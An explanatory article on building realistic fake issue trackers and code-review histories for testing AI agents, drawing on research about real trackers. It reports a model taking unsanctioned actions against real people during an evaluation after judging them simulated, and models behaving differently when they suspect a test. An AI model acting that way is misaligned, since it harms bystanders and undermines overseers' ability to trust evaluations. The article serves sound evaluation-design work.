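# Fabricating issue trackers, pull-request discussions and code review histories

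## What are issues, pull requests and code reviews, and why fabricate them?

Programmers who work on the same software keep two records of it. One is the code with all its earlier versions, which a version-control program called Git stores in a repository. The other is the discussion about the code, including complaints, proposals, objections to those proposals, and decisions. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, keeps both records together, and they often link to each other. Other hosting sites have similar features under other names.

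Researchers now test AI agents inside simulated software projects, and a project with code but no discussion looks fake. So they copy existing discussions, write their own or have a model generate them.

### One bug, from report to fix

In an invented example, a small command-line tool prints the average size of the files in a folder, but crashes when the folder is empty because it divides by the number of files. A user opens an issue, which is a numbered entry in the project's tracker for a bug report, feature request or question. The title is "Crash on empty folder", the body contains the error message, and the tracker assigns the number 41. A maintainer (someone with permission to change the project's code) adds the label "bug", a short tag for sorting, and asks in a comment which version the user runs, and the user answers. An issue can also have a milestone and an assignee, according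 to GitHub's *About issues*, and a project can set up a template so that reporters include the facts the maintainers need.

A contributor then starts a branch, a separate line of work on the same code, and saves an edit there as a commit: a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. The lines that a change adds and removes are its diff. Here the diff has two added lines, which the plus signs mark:

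```
+    if count == 0:
+        return 0
     return total / count
```

To get this into the main code, the contributor opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project and has its own description, discussion and outcome. It gets the number 43 because issues and pull requests share one number sequence and somebody has since opened issue 42. The description ends with a closing reference, "Fixes #41", so the platform automatically closes issue 41 when the pull request merges. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine keywords that work this way.

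A pull request has separate views for the conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks and the changed files, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. In the changed files, the maintainer clicks on the line `return 0` and writes, "A folder full of empty files also gives 0. Can callers tell the two apart?" This is a review comment because it is attached to a particular line of the diff. A general comment, such as "thanks, this bit me too", belongs to the pull request as a whole. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, a reply sent by email appears among the general comments, not in the review.

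The contributor agrees and pushes a second commit, which changes `return 0` to `return None`. The pull request now has a second revision. A revision is one of the successive states of a pull request. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make (comment, approve, request changes). The maintainer approves the pull request and merges it. The commits become part of the main code, and issue 41 closes. Later readers can see two threads, one for the issue and one for the pull request. A thread is an issue or pull request together with all its comments and events in chronological order.

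In the second thread, the maintainer complains about a `return 0` that the finished code does not contain. The complaint was correct about the first revision but no longer applies to the second, and a reader can't tell this from its wording.

### What the platform records besides text

Each of those steps also left structured data. GitHub's *Issue event types* documents more than forty kinds of event, including labelling, renaming, closing, reopening, assigning, merging and referring to one thread from another. Most events store the account that acted, the time and, if a commit was involved, its hash. Git computes this identifier from the commit's contents.

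An issue thread may contain little prose. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for timeline events* gives a real example from issue 493 in the company's public roadmap, with four entries, only one of which is a comment. An organisation account locked the issue at 20:49:13 on 13 April 2022, and a different account labelled it "beta" twenty-one seconds later. Five weeks later, that second account removed one bracketed word from the title. About five hours after that, a third account, listed as a collaborator, posted a one-line comment that the feature had shipped.

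A fabricated history has to supply the other three as well, and they have to obey the platform's rules. Some of the rules are easy to miss:

- Issue and pull request numbers never overlap within a repository, so a tracker with both an issue 12 and a pull request 12 could not exist on GitHub.
- A review stores the hash of the latest commit at the moment of the review. In the example above the approval points at the second revision. An approval dated Monday that points at a commit the author first pushed on Tuesday is impossible.
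- Closing keywords in a description take effect only if the pull request targets the repository's default branch. If it targets another branch, the platform ignores them and the issue stays open.
- A closing keyword in a commit message does close the issue, but the pull request that contains the commit does not appear as linked.
- The author of a pull request can ask a particular person for a review only with write access to the repository, which a first-time outside contributor normally lacks.

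How much of this detail a test needs depends on what the agent can see. An agent given a plain text file of comments will never see a review's commit hash, but one that can query the platform's API, or a simulated GitHub that responds like it, can compare every timestamp with every commit. A language model that is good at imitating how developers talk could still break any of the rules above, because developers' comments don't reveal them.

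### Why test builders want such a history

Agents already work among issues and reviews. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) cites AIDev, a dataset that records 930,292 pull requests by agents in 116,211 repositories. Agents also act on the discussion. GitHub advises people who review a pull request by Copilot, its coding agent, to submit their comments in one batch, because Copilot may otherwise start working on individual comments before the reviewer has finished. A test project without such comments is an unusual setting for an agent that regularly reads them.

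Many tests of AI systems also could not run without the text of an issue, because the issue is the task. SWE-bench, a benchmark from October 2023, gives an AI system the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The system changes the code, and the evaluators then run tests that fail without the original developers' fix and pass with it. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 papers on this kind of task. At least one benchmark in the survey, MULocBench, requires systems to find relevant places in comments and commits as well as in source files.

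Tests for misalignment, which check whether a model will do things its operators would not accept, need the history for another reason. The builder usually wants the agent to come across a particular fact. For example, a test might examine what an agent does when it learns that a colleague quietly switched off a safety check. The natural place for that fact is a comment in a code review from some months earlier. If no other pull request in the project has any discussion, the comment will stand out. It needs dull threads around it, about things like version numbers and broken links, written by people who had nothing to do with the safety check.

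The worry behind this is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or measurable, that it is being tested. A model that has it may behave differently in the test than in ordinary use, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats what a model represents internally about being in a test separately from what it says or does about it.

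Fabricated discussions can address only some of the reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the environment, such as a tool response that looks fake. Discussion threads are part of the environment. If nobody would yet give the task to an agent, the model has good grounds for suspicion however convincing the tracker is, and the report acknowledges that this kind of awareness may be unavoidable.

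An incident at the same institute showed how closely models inspect their surroundings. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the evaluation, and described them in its reasoning as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how it reached that conclusion. The model often relied on a file named CLAUDE.md in the maintainer's repository, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. It inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent. The investigators call the inference invalid, because a human who uses AI coding tools would have the same file. When they asked models directly whether the maintainer was real, one said of such open signs of AI use, "Real developers rarely broadcast this; exercise designers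 plant it."

This was a real repository, so the model was wrong. Models do reason about what an exercise designer would have planted, and a planted item that stands out will prompt them to do so. But if a model can mistake a real project for a fabricated one, no amount of care will make a fabricated project convincing every time. Järviniemi and colleagues dropped OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from part of their analysis because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the results.

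An unconvincing staged project can make a model look better than it is, and it may also make one look worse. In the experiments that followed the incident, a model that suspected an alignment test generally held back from the attack. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work by Kirk and colleagues that suggests the opposite error. They used Gram, a framework for auditing agents that run on Google's Gemini models, and measured sabotage fell to near zero when the environments were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. The two changes were made together, so the result does not isolate the effect of realism. Still, a builder cannot know which way to correct a result from an unconvincing project.

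### Copied, hand-written or generated

The obvious way to get realistic discussion is to copy it, as SWE-bench did. SWE-bench collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and kept 2,294 of them as tasks. The text is real because developers wrote it for each other, and it includes their vagueness and in-jokes.

Copying real threads gives the builder less control over their content. Real reporters often know what is wrong and say so. A study by Aleithan and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found the solution stated outright in the issue text of 32.67% of SWE-bench tasks. This is solution leakage, where the issue or its comments give away the fix. Builders can filter the tasks they copy, and OpenAI had 93 software engineers judge how clear the descriptions were in 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. But filtering tends to discard the harder and more ambiguous cases, which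 removes some of the realism that copying was meant to provide. Adding material is harder than removing it, because a builder who wants a copied thread to mention an outage that never happened has to make the commits, dates and other threads agree with it.

The models under test have probably also seen text copied from public projects during training. The survey reports that models can name the faulty file from the issue description alone, without access to the repository. Blocking the internet and removing later commits stops an agent from looking up the fix, but the model may still remember it. Newer issues help for a while, but they have to be collected and checked repeatedly. A model that remembers a famous thread might also notice edits to it, though this is conjecture.

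Companies have plenty of text that models have not seen, but privacy is an obstacle to using it. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes two methods that do something similar with records of AI use instead of tracker threads. One replays real agent sessions and appends a test prompt. The other removes identifying details from production conversations and has a candidate model continue them, and models suspected a test there about as often as in live traffic. A tracker would be harder to clean than a conversation because one person's name appears in mentions, quoted replies, commit authorship and sometimes the code, and every occurrence needs the same replacement. Public threads also raise privacy concerns, since their authors did not write them to appear as characters in a test.

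Writing by hand reverses most of this. The builder decides every fact, exposes nobody, and produces text that no model has been trained on. But it is laborious, and a few writers can produce only a few distinct voices, while a real project may have hundreds of contributors. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated workplace services that a tester can reset to a chosen state and replay exactly. It reports that the project took over 16,000 hours of expert time, although that includes building the services as well as filling them. Hand-writing therefore makes most sense for the handful of threads that determine a test's result.

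A language model therefore has to generate most of the material. This is cheap, the builder can specify what happens, and the people in it need not exist. The text is also new, though once the builder publishes it, it can enter training data like any other fixed benchmark. The weak point is realism. Souly and colleagues worked with Petri, a tool in which one model simulates users and tool responses for another, and found that without enough guidance the simulating model invented suspiciously convenient tools and gave responses that seemed obviously fake. They got better results when they inspected the requests that Anthropic's Claude Code sends and gave the simulator similar tools and context. They also had a model summarise real coding sessions from inside the institute and ran the summarised tasks in simulation, so the tasks came from real work but the text around them was new.

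Mixtures like that one, which take the pattern of events from real material and generate the prose, are probably the sensible default. They still leave a problem specific to generated discussion of code. The maintainer who complained about `return 0` was looking at the line. A model may generate such a complaint from that line, from a later version of it, or only from general patterns in what reviewers say, and the complaint can read equally well in each case.

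## What does a real issue tracker contain?

A builder who wants generated threads to resemble those in a real tracker needs to know what real trackers contain. Researchers have measured much of this, mostly to help maintainers manage their workload. But they studied different projects and used different definitions, and some of their figures, such as how many issues go unanswered, differ by more than a factor of ten.

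### What people file, and how many people file it

Most issues are bug reports. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 171,819 issues that people opened in 101 popular open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. About 70% described a possible defect. The rest were mainly feature requests, support questions and documentation suggestions.

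In *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023), Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues sorted by hand a sample of 383 issues from 34 runtime systems (software such as Node.js that executes programs). Requests for new features or changes were the most common (24%), followed by failures of automated tests (16%), wrong behaviour (15%), questions (10%), crashes and similar errors (10%) and trouble with building or installing (10%). Most of the rest concerned memory, speed or documentation.

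Jira, a tracker that many companies use for planning as well as for bugs, has a different mix. *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories* (Montgomery, Lüders and Maalej, 2022) covers 2.7 million issues from 16 public Jira sites, including those of Apache, MongoDB and Qt. By declared type, 51% were maintenance, 30% requirements, 18% development tasks and 1% user support. Differences between the projects may explain part of the gap between 1% support here and the 10% questions that Tamanna and colleagues found. But Montgomery and colleagues relied on the recorded types, while Tamanna and colleagues read the issues, so they could notice questions that had been filed as bugs.

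Threads are short on average. The issues that Liu and colleagues collected had just under four comments each, and those on Jira had about three, along with twelve recorded changes to fields such as status, priority or assignee. Liu and colleagues also counted 148,774 accounts, nearly one per issue, so many people in an open-source tracker must report one problem and never return. Among reports with no known AI involvement, 66% came from ordinary use of the software and only 6% from reading the source code.

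Projects use labels differently. In the runtime systems, 83% of issues had a label and 28% had an assignee. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (Alam and Roy, 2025) covers about 21,000 issues from 197 repositories of scientific workflow systems, which run chains of data analyses. Of those issues, 54% had a label and 20% had an assignee. Most of the repositories used no labels. The others used 296 distinct labels, and projects had invented seven of the ten most common themselves, such as "paper cuts".

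### Duplicates

Duplicate bug reports have two main causes, according to *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022). Some people don't search first, or search and fail to recognise their problem in someone else's words. Others know about the earlier report but file again because they are tired of waiting. Contributors also duplicate each other's fixes. *Looking for related discussions on GitHub Discussions* (Lima, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 70,686 duplicate links on GitHub, 41% of which concerned pull requests.

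Each tracker has its own way of marking a duplicate:

- In Bugzilla, which Mozilla and Eclipse use, someone sets the report's resolution field to "duplicate" and enters the number of the other report.
- Jira has typed links, so one issue "duplicates" another and the other "is duplicated by" it. A separate type, "clone", is for deliberate copies, for example when an old bug comes back in a newer version.
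- On GitHub the standard form is a comment, "Duplicate of #41". Nothing obliges anyone to write it that way, and people also write "dup with #41". In one issue from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the only evidence is that a bot suggested an earlier issue and the reporter agreed.

Zhang and colleagues found that duplicates made up 2.7% of closed reports from 2018 to 2020 in Hadoop, 2.8% in Kibana, 3.7% in Spark, 5.2% in Eclipse, 7% in VS Code and 10.4% in Mozilla. Groups of reports about the same bug had two or three members on average, but the largest group in Mozilla had 151. The percentages are probably too low because they leave out duplicates that nobody marked.

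Most duplicates lead to little conversation. *Software Development Analytics in Practice* (2020), a literature review, summarises a study in which developers identified more than half of them within half a day, mostly without any discussion. But Zhang and colleagues cite cases that took thousands of days and involved up to 230 comments and 75 people.

To test software that detects duplicates, researchers first need a list of true ones. For GitHub, Zhang and colleagues searched the comments for variants of the standard phrase and then checked 384 of the resulting pairs by hand in each of two projects. Three were wrong in Kibana and 21 in VS Code. They then gave each tool a new report and had it rank the reports from the preceding year. The score is the share of duplicates for which the right group appears among the first *k* suggestions:

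RR@*k* = *n<sub>k</sub>* / *m*

Here *m* is the number of duplicates in the test and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number for which the tool succeeded. With five suggestions, the best tools succeeded in roughly 40% to 60% of cases. An older method that mainly compares words beat newer neural networks on most of the projects. Hiding the descriptions of the Eclipse reports from this older method lowered its success rate with ten suggestions from 72% to 57%, while hiding the product, component or priority lowered it by at most three percentage points.

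A real duplicate usually shares some vocabulary with the original, but often not enough for a search to match them. A language model that creates a duplicate by rewriting an existing report would probably keep too much of its wording. Builders could check this by running a duplicate-detection tool on their fabricated tracker. If it finds nearly every duplicate, the duplicates are too similar to the originals.

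### Refusals, silence and long waits

GitHub gives every new repository a label called "wontfix", for issues that the project does not intend to pursue. In *Deciphering WONTFIX*, Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025) looked at the 3,132 repositories that had at least 10,000 stars (a star is a user's bookmark) in March 2024. Of these, 927 (29.6%) had used the label at least once. Almost all of those used it on issues, and about a third used it on pull requests. Some projects rename the label or add a symbol such as a skull and bones, so the true share may be higher.

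The researchers then read 400 of the 44,376 refused issues, with all their comments, and sorted the reasons into eight themes.

| Theme | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 25% | Nobody engaged, often because the report was too vague or too complex |
| User-specific | 15% | The problem occurred only on the reporter's own setup |
| Workaround | 14% | The reporter got a way around the problem |
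| Unsupported | 11% | The change was infeasible or not worth the added complexity |
| External project | 10% | The fault lay in other software that the project depends on |
| No interest | 9% | Neither maintainers nor users wanted it |
| Duplicate | 8% | Another issue or a later version already covered it |
| Not English | 7% | The report was in another language |

Curtis and colleagues class five themes (no discussion, user-specific, external project, duplicate and not English) as within the reporter's control, and conclude that reporters could have avoided about 65% of refusals. That seems generous to the maintainers, because "no discussion" describes how the thread looks, not why the project refused, and a bot that closes inactive threads may have applied some of the labels. Someone building a fabricated tracker needs to match how real threads look, and a quarter of the refused issues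 contain no explanation. Every report in the sample that was not in English went unanswered.

Projects also refuse issues filed by their own contributors. In an earlier sample of 667 refused issues from 97 projects, *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019) reports that only 43% came from end users who had not contributed to the project.

Estimates of how many issues get no response range from under 1% to a third. Tamanna and colleagues found 0.69% in the runtime systems, and Alam and Roy found 11% in the scientific workflow systems, where unanswered issues made up 36% of open issues. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) reports a third for academic researchers' repositories. Owners there answered fewer than half of the issues, and often took more than three weeks to do so.

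Staffing probably explains much of this, because large companies help run several of the runtime systems, while nobody may be paid to maintain a researcher's old code. The results also depend on the definition of "ignored". Tamanna and colleagues called an issue ignored only if it had no comment, label or assignee. Microsoft's .NET, which supplied nearly half of their issues, had none by this measure. A project that labels new issues automatically would get the same result even if nobody read them.

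Closing times vary widely. In the scientific workflow systems, half of the closed issues closed within 18 days, but the mean was 191 days. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports a median of 15 days and a mean of 164 for Galaxy, one of those systems. The slowest issue in the runtime systems took 11.2 years to close. These figures exclude issues that were still open, which made up 17% of the total in the runtime systems, 31% in the scientific workflow systems and 34% in Galaxy.

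Galaxy issues with comments were more likely to close than those without, but when they did close, they took longer, with a median of 19 days compared with 8. Issues with a checklist took 105 days. People often close the issues they open, and did so for 25% of closed issues in the workflow systems and 30% in the runtime systems. It is therefore quite ordinary for someone to report a problem and close the issue a week later without anyone else commenting.

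Many threads also end without a decision. Maintainers said definitively whether the bug was real in only about 57% of the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied.

### What reporters leave out or get wrong

Zimmermann and colleagues made *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* the title of a paper in 2008. Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about report quality, looked for seven elements in each report. Among reports with no known AI involvement, these were missing or insufficient in the following shares:

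- expected behaviour, 43%
- steps to reproduce the problem, 38%
- environment, such as the version and operating system, 29%
- the conditions that trigger the problem, 22%
- observed behaviour, 16%
- a summary, 10%
- the affected component, 8%

Reports that involved AI were more complete, with only about a quarter lacking the steps to reproduce the bug or the expected behaviour. A model that writes reports for an invented tracker will probably also make them too complete, so the reporters will seem unusually careful.

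Deleting elements at random would not be enough to correct this, because maintainers confirm more complete reports more often. Of the reports that got a verdict, they confirmed 60% of the most complete, 49% of the middling and 38% of the least complete. A missing component had the strongest association with rejection, while a missing environment had none. But a thorough report does not guarantee attention. Alam and Roy compared open and closed issues and found almost no difference between them in the length of the description or the presence of code.

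Reporters also guess at causes and are often wrong. Excluding explicitly AI-generated material, maintainers rejected 55% of the technical claims in the reports and 50% of the proposed fixes. Even when they confirmed a bug, they rejected about a third of the claims and fixes that came with it. Many issues in SWE-bench do state the correct solution, but it contains only issues that somebody fixed. A generator that works backwards from a fix has a similar bias towards reporters who are right.

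Maintainers took about two actions per report in the first thirty days. Most often they looked into the code (0.7 times per report) or suggested a fix (0.5). They tried to reproduce the problem about 0.3 times per report, and asked for more information about as often. Since well over a third of reports lacked steps to reproduce, maintainers must have let many incomplete reports pass without asking for what was missing. A fabricated tracker in which maintainers always ask for the version number is therefore unrealistic.

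Issues are also sorted unreliably. According to Montgomery and colleagues, *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (Herzig et al., 2013) found that about a third of issues labeled as bugs were something else. Some errors are corrected after filing. Between 2018 and 2020, a quarter of Mozilla's reports moved to a different component, compared with 12% of Eclipse's, and about one title in nine changed in each project.

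### What a generator would have to reproduce

A generated tracker would need to resemble real ones in at least these respects:

| Property | Measured value | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Many people who appear once or twice | Nearly one account per issue | 101 popular projects (Liu and colleagues) |
| Patchy labels and few assignees | 54% to 83% labelled, 20% to 28% assigned | Workflow systems (Alam and Roy), runtime systems (Tamanna and colleagues) |
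| Duplicates in different words | 2.7% to 10.4% of closed reports | Six large projects (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Refusals without an explanation | 25% of "wontfix" issues | Projects with 10,000 stars or more (Curtis and colleagues) |
| Issues that nobody answers | 0.7% to about 33% | Runtime systems (Tamanna and colleagues), researchers' repositories (*How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*) |
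| Quick closures with a long tail | Median 18 days, mean 191 | Workflow systems (Alam and Roy) |
| Incomplete reports | 38% lack steps to reproduce | 101 popular projects (Liu and colleagues) |
| Wrong diagnoses | Maintainers reject 55% of technical claims | 101 popular projects (Liu and colleagues) |
| Wrong types | Roughly a third of issues with a bug label | Herzig's study, cited by Montgomery and colleagues |

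For a tracker with 200 issues, this would mean roughly 5 to 20 duplicates, 35 to 68 issues still open, and 1 to 67 that nobody answered. The last range is too wide to use until the builder decides what kind of project it is and how many people maintain it.

Hardly any of these figures describe a small company. The duplicate rates come from six projects that each had between about 9,500 and 194,000 closed reports in three years. .NET and Node.js supplied three-fifths of the runtime issues, and Apache supplied more than a third of the Jira issues. Liu et al. and Curtis et al. both chose projects by star count, and Curtis et al. warn that their findings may not hold for private repositories.

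In a private tracker, most reporters are colleagues, or support staff writing on behalf of customers. Such a tracker probably has far fewer accounts, more assignees, more planned work like the development tasks on Jira, and hardly any refusals because of language. Duplicates could be rarer because people can ask each other first, or more common if ten customers hit the same outage. Missing details and uneven closing times seem more likely to carry over, because they come from a shortage of time rather than from reporters being strangers. These differences and similarities are guesses, but a builder with access to a real private tracker could check many of them by counting the same properties there, without copying any of its text.

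## What do people say in code review, and what do they leave unsaid?

Pull requests attract even less discussion than issues. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) covers 139 papers published up to 2019. Pull requests in open-source projects drew two or three comments on average, and one or two reviewers responded. There is much less evidence about companies. Of the 48 studies in the review that measured how reviews turn out, 41 used open-source data.

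### How much reviewers write

With averages this low, many pull requests may get no comments at all. Four of the studies counted changes that reviewers accepted without comment, to see how this relates to software quality. Five counted hasty approvals, which they defined as faster than 200 lines of code an hour, such as approving a ten-line change in under three minutes.

The comments are also short. Ahmed and Eisty (2025), in *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, report that review comments in existing datasets have a median size of 35, a couple of sentences at most.

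Some pull requests get far more discussion than others, and Davila and Nunes report several patterns:

- Newcomers to a project get more comments than people who know its code well.
- Reviewers are more likely to discuss a large change than a small one, but they write fewer comments for its size.
- Pull requests that someone closed and later reopened had seven comments on average, compared with two for the rest.
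- Files with a history of defects get shorter discussions, and more of their revisions pass without any comment from a reviewer.

A language model would probably get the last of these backwards and give the most troublesome file the longest arguments.

Reviews in open source take a median of three to four days, and the first response usually comes quickly. But some projects are slow. In Rails, a web framework, more than 40% of pull requests took over ten days to close.

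### What the comments are about

Developers say they review code mainly to find defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. They found reviews were less about defects than people expected.

In *DeepCRCEval*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 comments from each of two collections of open-source review comments that researchers use to train automatic reviewers. They sorted the comments into Bird and Bacchelli's categories, plus one for meaningless text. The Tufano dataset pairs comments with single Java functions, and the CodeReviewer dataset pairs them with diffs in several languages.

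| What the comment does | Tufano | CodeReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an improvement to the code | 43% | 26% |
| Points out a defect | 21% | 13% |
| Seeks or gives an understanding of the code | 5% | 19% |
| Social communication | 12% | 18% |
| Meaningless text | 11% | 8% |
| Anything else, such as testing or sharing knowledge | 8% | 16% |

With samples this small, the larger percentages could be off by nearly ten points either way. But in both datasets, suggestions for improvement were twice as common as defects.

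Davila and Nunes describe a study by Beller and colleagues, who found that about three-quarters of the changes during code review made the code easier to maintain and one-quarter altered what it did. The study also found that between 10% and 22% of the changes did not come from a reviewer's comment, so the people who wrote the code must have made them on their own initiative. A fabricated pull request can therefore have a second revision that no reviewer asked for.

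Malik, Carver and Eisty (2025), in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development*, surveyed 61 engineers who write software for scientists. Asked what problems reviews identify, the engineers most often named coding mistakes and design issues. Yet Davila and Nunes cite a study that found little discussion of design in reviews. A builder who asks developers what they remember of their reviews may therefore get a more serious picture than the threads would give.

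Lu and colleagues found that 38% of comments in the Tufano sample and 46% in the CodeReviewer sample were questions. Some of these are suggestions, since reviewers often propose an alternative by asking about it. "Why not return None?" may mean "return None". An author who answers such a question without changing anything may have misunderstood it or politely refused.

### How many comments are useful

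The usual definition of a useful comment comes from Microsoft. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird asked developers what made a review useful, and the developers said they valued comments that helped them improve the code and led to a change. The researchers then labelled comments by hand and used them to train a decision tree, a program that sorts items through a series of simple tests. They applied the tree to 1.5 million comments. *Explaining Explanation* (2023) lists some of its inputs: whether the thread was resolved, whether the comments' tone was positive or negative, and whether the code changed afterwards.

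*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 34.5% of review comments at Microsoft were not useful. It also cites a study by Rahman and colleagues, who found 44.5% in another company's projects. The share was lower in OpenDev, an open-source community. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) found that 602 of the 2,654 comments in their dataset (23%) were not useful.

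These figures are not quite comparable. Turzo and Bosu counted a comment as useful if the code's author thanked the reviewer or otherwise acknowledged the point, which is easier to achieve than a change to the code. A third public dataset, from Google's Chromium browser, does not help settle the rate. Ahmed and Eisty explain that its creators collected 2,994 useful comments automatically, by looking for authors who had clicked a "Done" button, and then found 800 others by hand, so the proportion of useful comments depends on when they stopped looking.

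A comment that fails this test can also still help the review. Authors at Microsoft did not count clarifying questions as useful, though the answers may have helped the reviewer decide. A comment that persuades the author to make the code worse can pass the test.

The main point for anyone building these histories is that between a quarter and almost half of review comments lead to no change. A model generating a thread can easily make every comment cause a change, because each new revision needs a reason and the comments supply one.

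Useful comments are worded somewhat differently from the rest. In *Code Review Comments*, Efstathiou and Spinellis (2018) revisited the lists of typical words published by the Microsoft researchers. Useful comments often contained "remove", "move" or "fix", while the others contained "leave", "keep" or "work". They point out that the first group describes changes and the second mostly doesn't. They also looked at which words most often appear within two words of a piece of code in four open-source projects. Between 22% and 30% of the top 50 were words that connect an argument, such as "because", "if" and "instead", so reviewers who mention a particular variable are often giving a reason.

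### Disagreement

Open conflict seems fairly rare. In the survey by Malik and colleagues, 56% of the engineers said they rarely or never experienced disagreement in code reviews. The respondents volunteered through professional networks and newsletters, and most worked in small teams, so the figure may not hold for a large project where most contributors are strangers.

When reviewers disagree, the platform records some of it. On GitHub, one reviewer can approve a pull request while another requests changes, and some other review tools let reviewers vote on a scale. Davila and Nunes summarise work by Hirao and colleagues, who compared individual votes with the final decision and found that experienced reviewers were more likely to have voted with it. Pull requests that involved a reviewer with a record of dissenting votes also tended to have longer discussions. A fabricated project could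 reproduce this by having the same one or two reviewers dissent more often than the others.

The review record may not show how a dispute ended. One engineer told Malik and colleagues that some disagreements end in a shared solution or a compromise, but when people can't agree, the senior person decides or the team votes. If the senior person decides in private, the thread may show only an objection followed by an approval.

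*Replication Can Improve Prior Results* (Chen, Stolee and Menzies, 2019) describes a pull request whose outcome is hard to interpret even with the discussion available. In August 2012 an outside contributor proposed a change to the interface of a contacts app to fix a bug linked in the description. Three days later a core member of the project commented on a file in the diff, and a second core member joined the discussion. The next day the contributor closed the pull request without merging it. The core team implemented its own solution to the same problem instead.

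This pull request is marked "closed", so a program that counts merged and unmerged pull requests would record a rejection, although the project did fix the problem. After reading the discussion, researchers in an earlier study concluded that the core members thought the problem itself was not appropriate for the project. But when Chen, Stolee and Menzies paid online workers to answer set questions about discussions including this one, the worker who read it concluded that nobody disputed the problem, only the proposed solution.

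Such a case takes more planning to fabricate than a plain rejection. Two people have to write different code for the same fix, and only the second version can appear in the project's history. The first contributor might be annoyed, or might never post again.

Tone is part of disagreement too. Ahmed and Eisty cite *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study at Google by Sadowski and colleagues, based on interviews, a survey and the logs of 9 million changes. It found that tone and unequal power can cause communication between authors and reviewers to break down. One engineer surveyed by Malik and colleagues had met "highly antagonistic" reviews on an earlier project. Another noted that comments can be so dry that they seem negative when the reviewer didn't intend it. Models that have learned to be polite probably won't write either kind of comment unless the builder asks for it.

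### People who stop replying

Silence is much easier to find than open conflict. Davila and Nunes report that in open-source projects, between 16% and 66% of changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. Finding a suitable reviewer can also be difficult. In one study, this was a problem in 4% to 30% of reviews, and those changes took 12 days longer to approve on average.

Reviewers also abandon reviews partway through. An engineer in the survey reported "many experiences where a reviewer simply stopped engaging". This may happen after the author has answered every point and pushed a new revision. On GitHub, a request for changes can stay on the pull request after the reviewer has lost interest.

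Authors disappear as well. Wang and colleagues, whose work Davila and Nunes also cover, sorted the reasons why people abandoned changes into 12 categories. The three most common were these:

1. Someone had already submitted a similar change.
2. Feedback was lacking, either because the author did not respond to the reviewers or because no one responded to the author.
3. The contributor had made an operating mistake.

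None of the three involves a reviewer showing that the code is wrong and the author giving up. A model asked for a rejected pull request will probably write that, because it makes a better story. A more ordinary one might have a single comment, no reply, and a closing event three months later.

Even authors who reply may not learn much. Ueda and colleagues found that authors kept introducing the same kinds of problems after human reviewers pointed them out, but not after an automated checker did. So a reviewer in a fabricated project can make the same complaint to the same person in March and again in June.

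### Reasons that never reach the thread

Lu and colleagues also checked whether someone could understand each comment from the code included with it in the dataset. The code was not enough for 45% of the comments in the Tufano sample and 54% in the CodeReviewer sample. Sometimes the missing context was just elsewhere in the same file, and sometimes it was in somebody's memory. One reviewer, who wanted to keep some shortcuts that the program didn't display, mentioned an earlier conversation without saying where it took place: "I seem to remember we spoke on this earlier in the opposite sense".

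Much of this talk happens outside the review tool. Davila and Nunes cite a study by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that developers also discussed reviews face to face and through other digital channels. Developers found these conversations useful and said they helped them understand why the code was designed the way it was. The explanation of the design is therefore the part of the conversation most likely to be missing from the thread. Developers sometimes also take a discussion offline to deal with a confusing review.

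Some of the missing reasons are in earlier reviews. Hirao and colleagues found that between 3% and 25% of reviews in six projects contained a link to another review. People linked to changes that theirs depended on, alternative solutions and the wider context, among other things. A program can't count the cases where a reviewer remembers an earlier argument but doesn't link to it.

Other reasons were never stated. Ebert and colleagues found that a missing rationale was among the most frequent causes of confusion in code reviews. Two people who have worked together for years may not need to explain their reasons. A participant in another survey thought that the wording of comments depends on the relationship, and that "As long as they can understand each-other all is well".

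A fabricated thread can imitate this with a comment such as "ok, as discussed". But somebody then has to decide what the two people discussed, because later threads and the code should be consistent with it. If the simulated company also has a chat system, an agent may look for the conversation there.

This also creates a difficulty for misalignment tests like the one with the switched-off safety check. In a real project, a reviewer might approve that change with a thumbs-up and no explanation, and the agent could read the whole thread without noticing anything. A comment explaining what happened and why it was wrong would make the fact easy to find but would look planted. One compromise is to split the information, for example between a terse approval and a question in another thread about why the check no longer runs.

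### The recommended comment and the usual one

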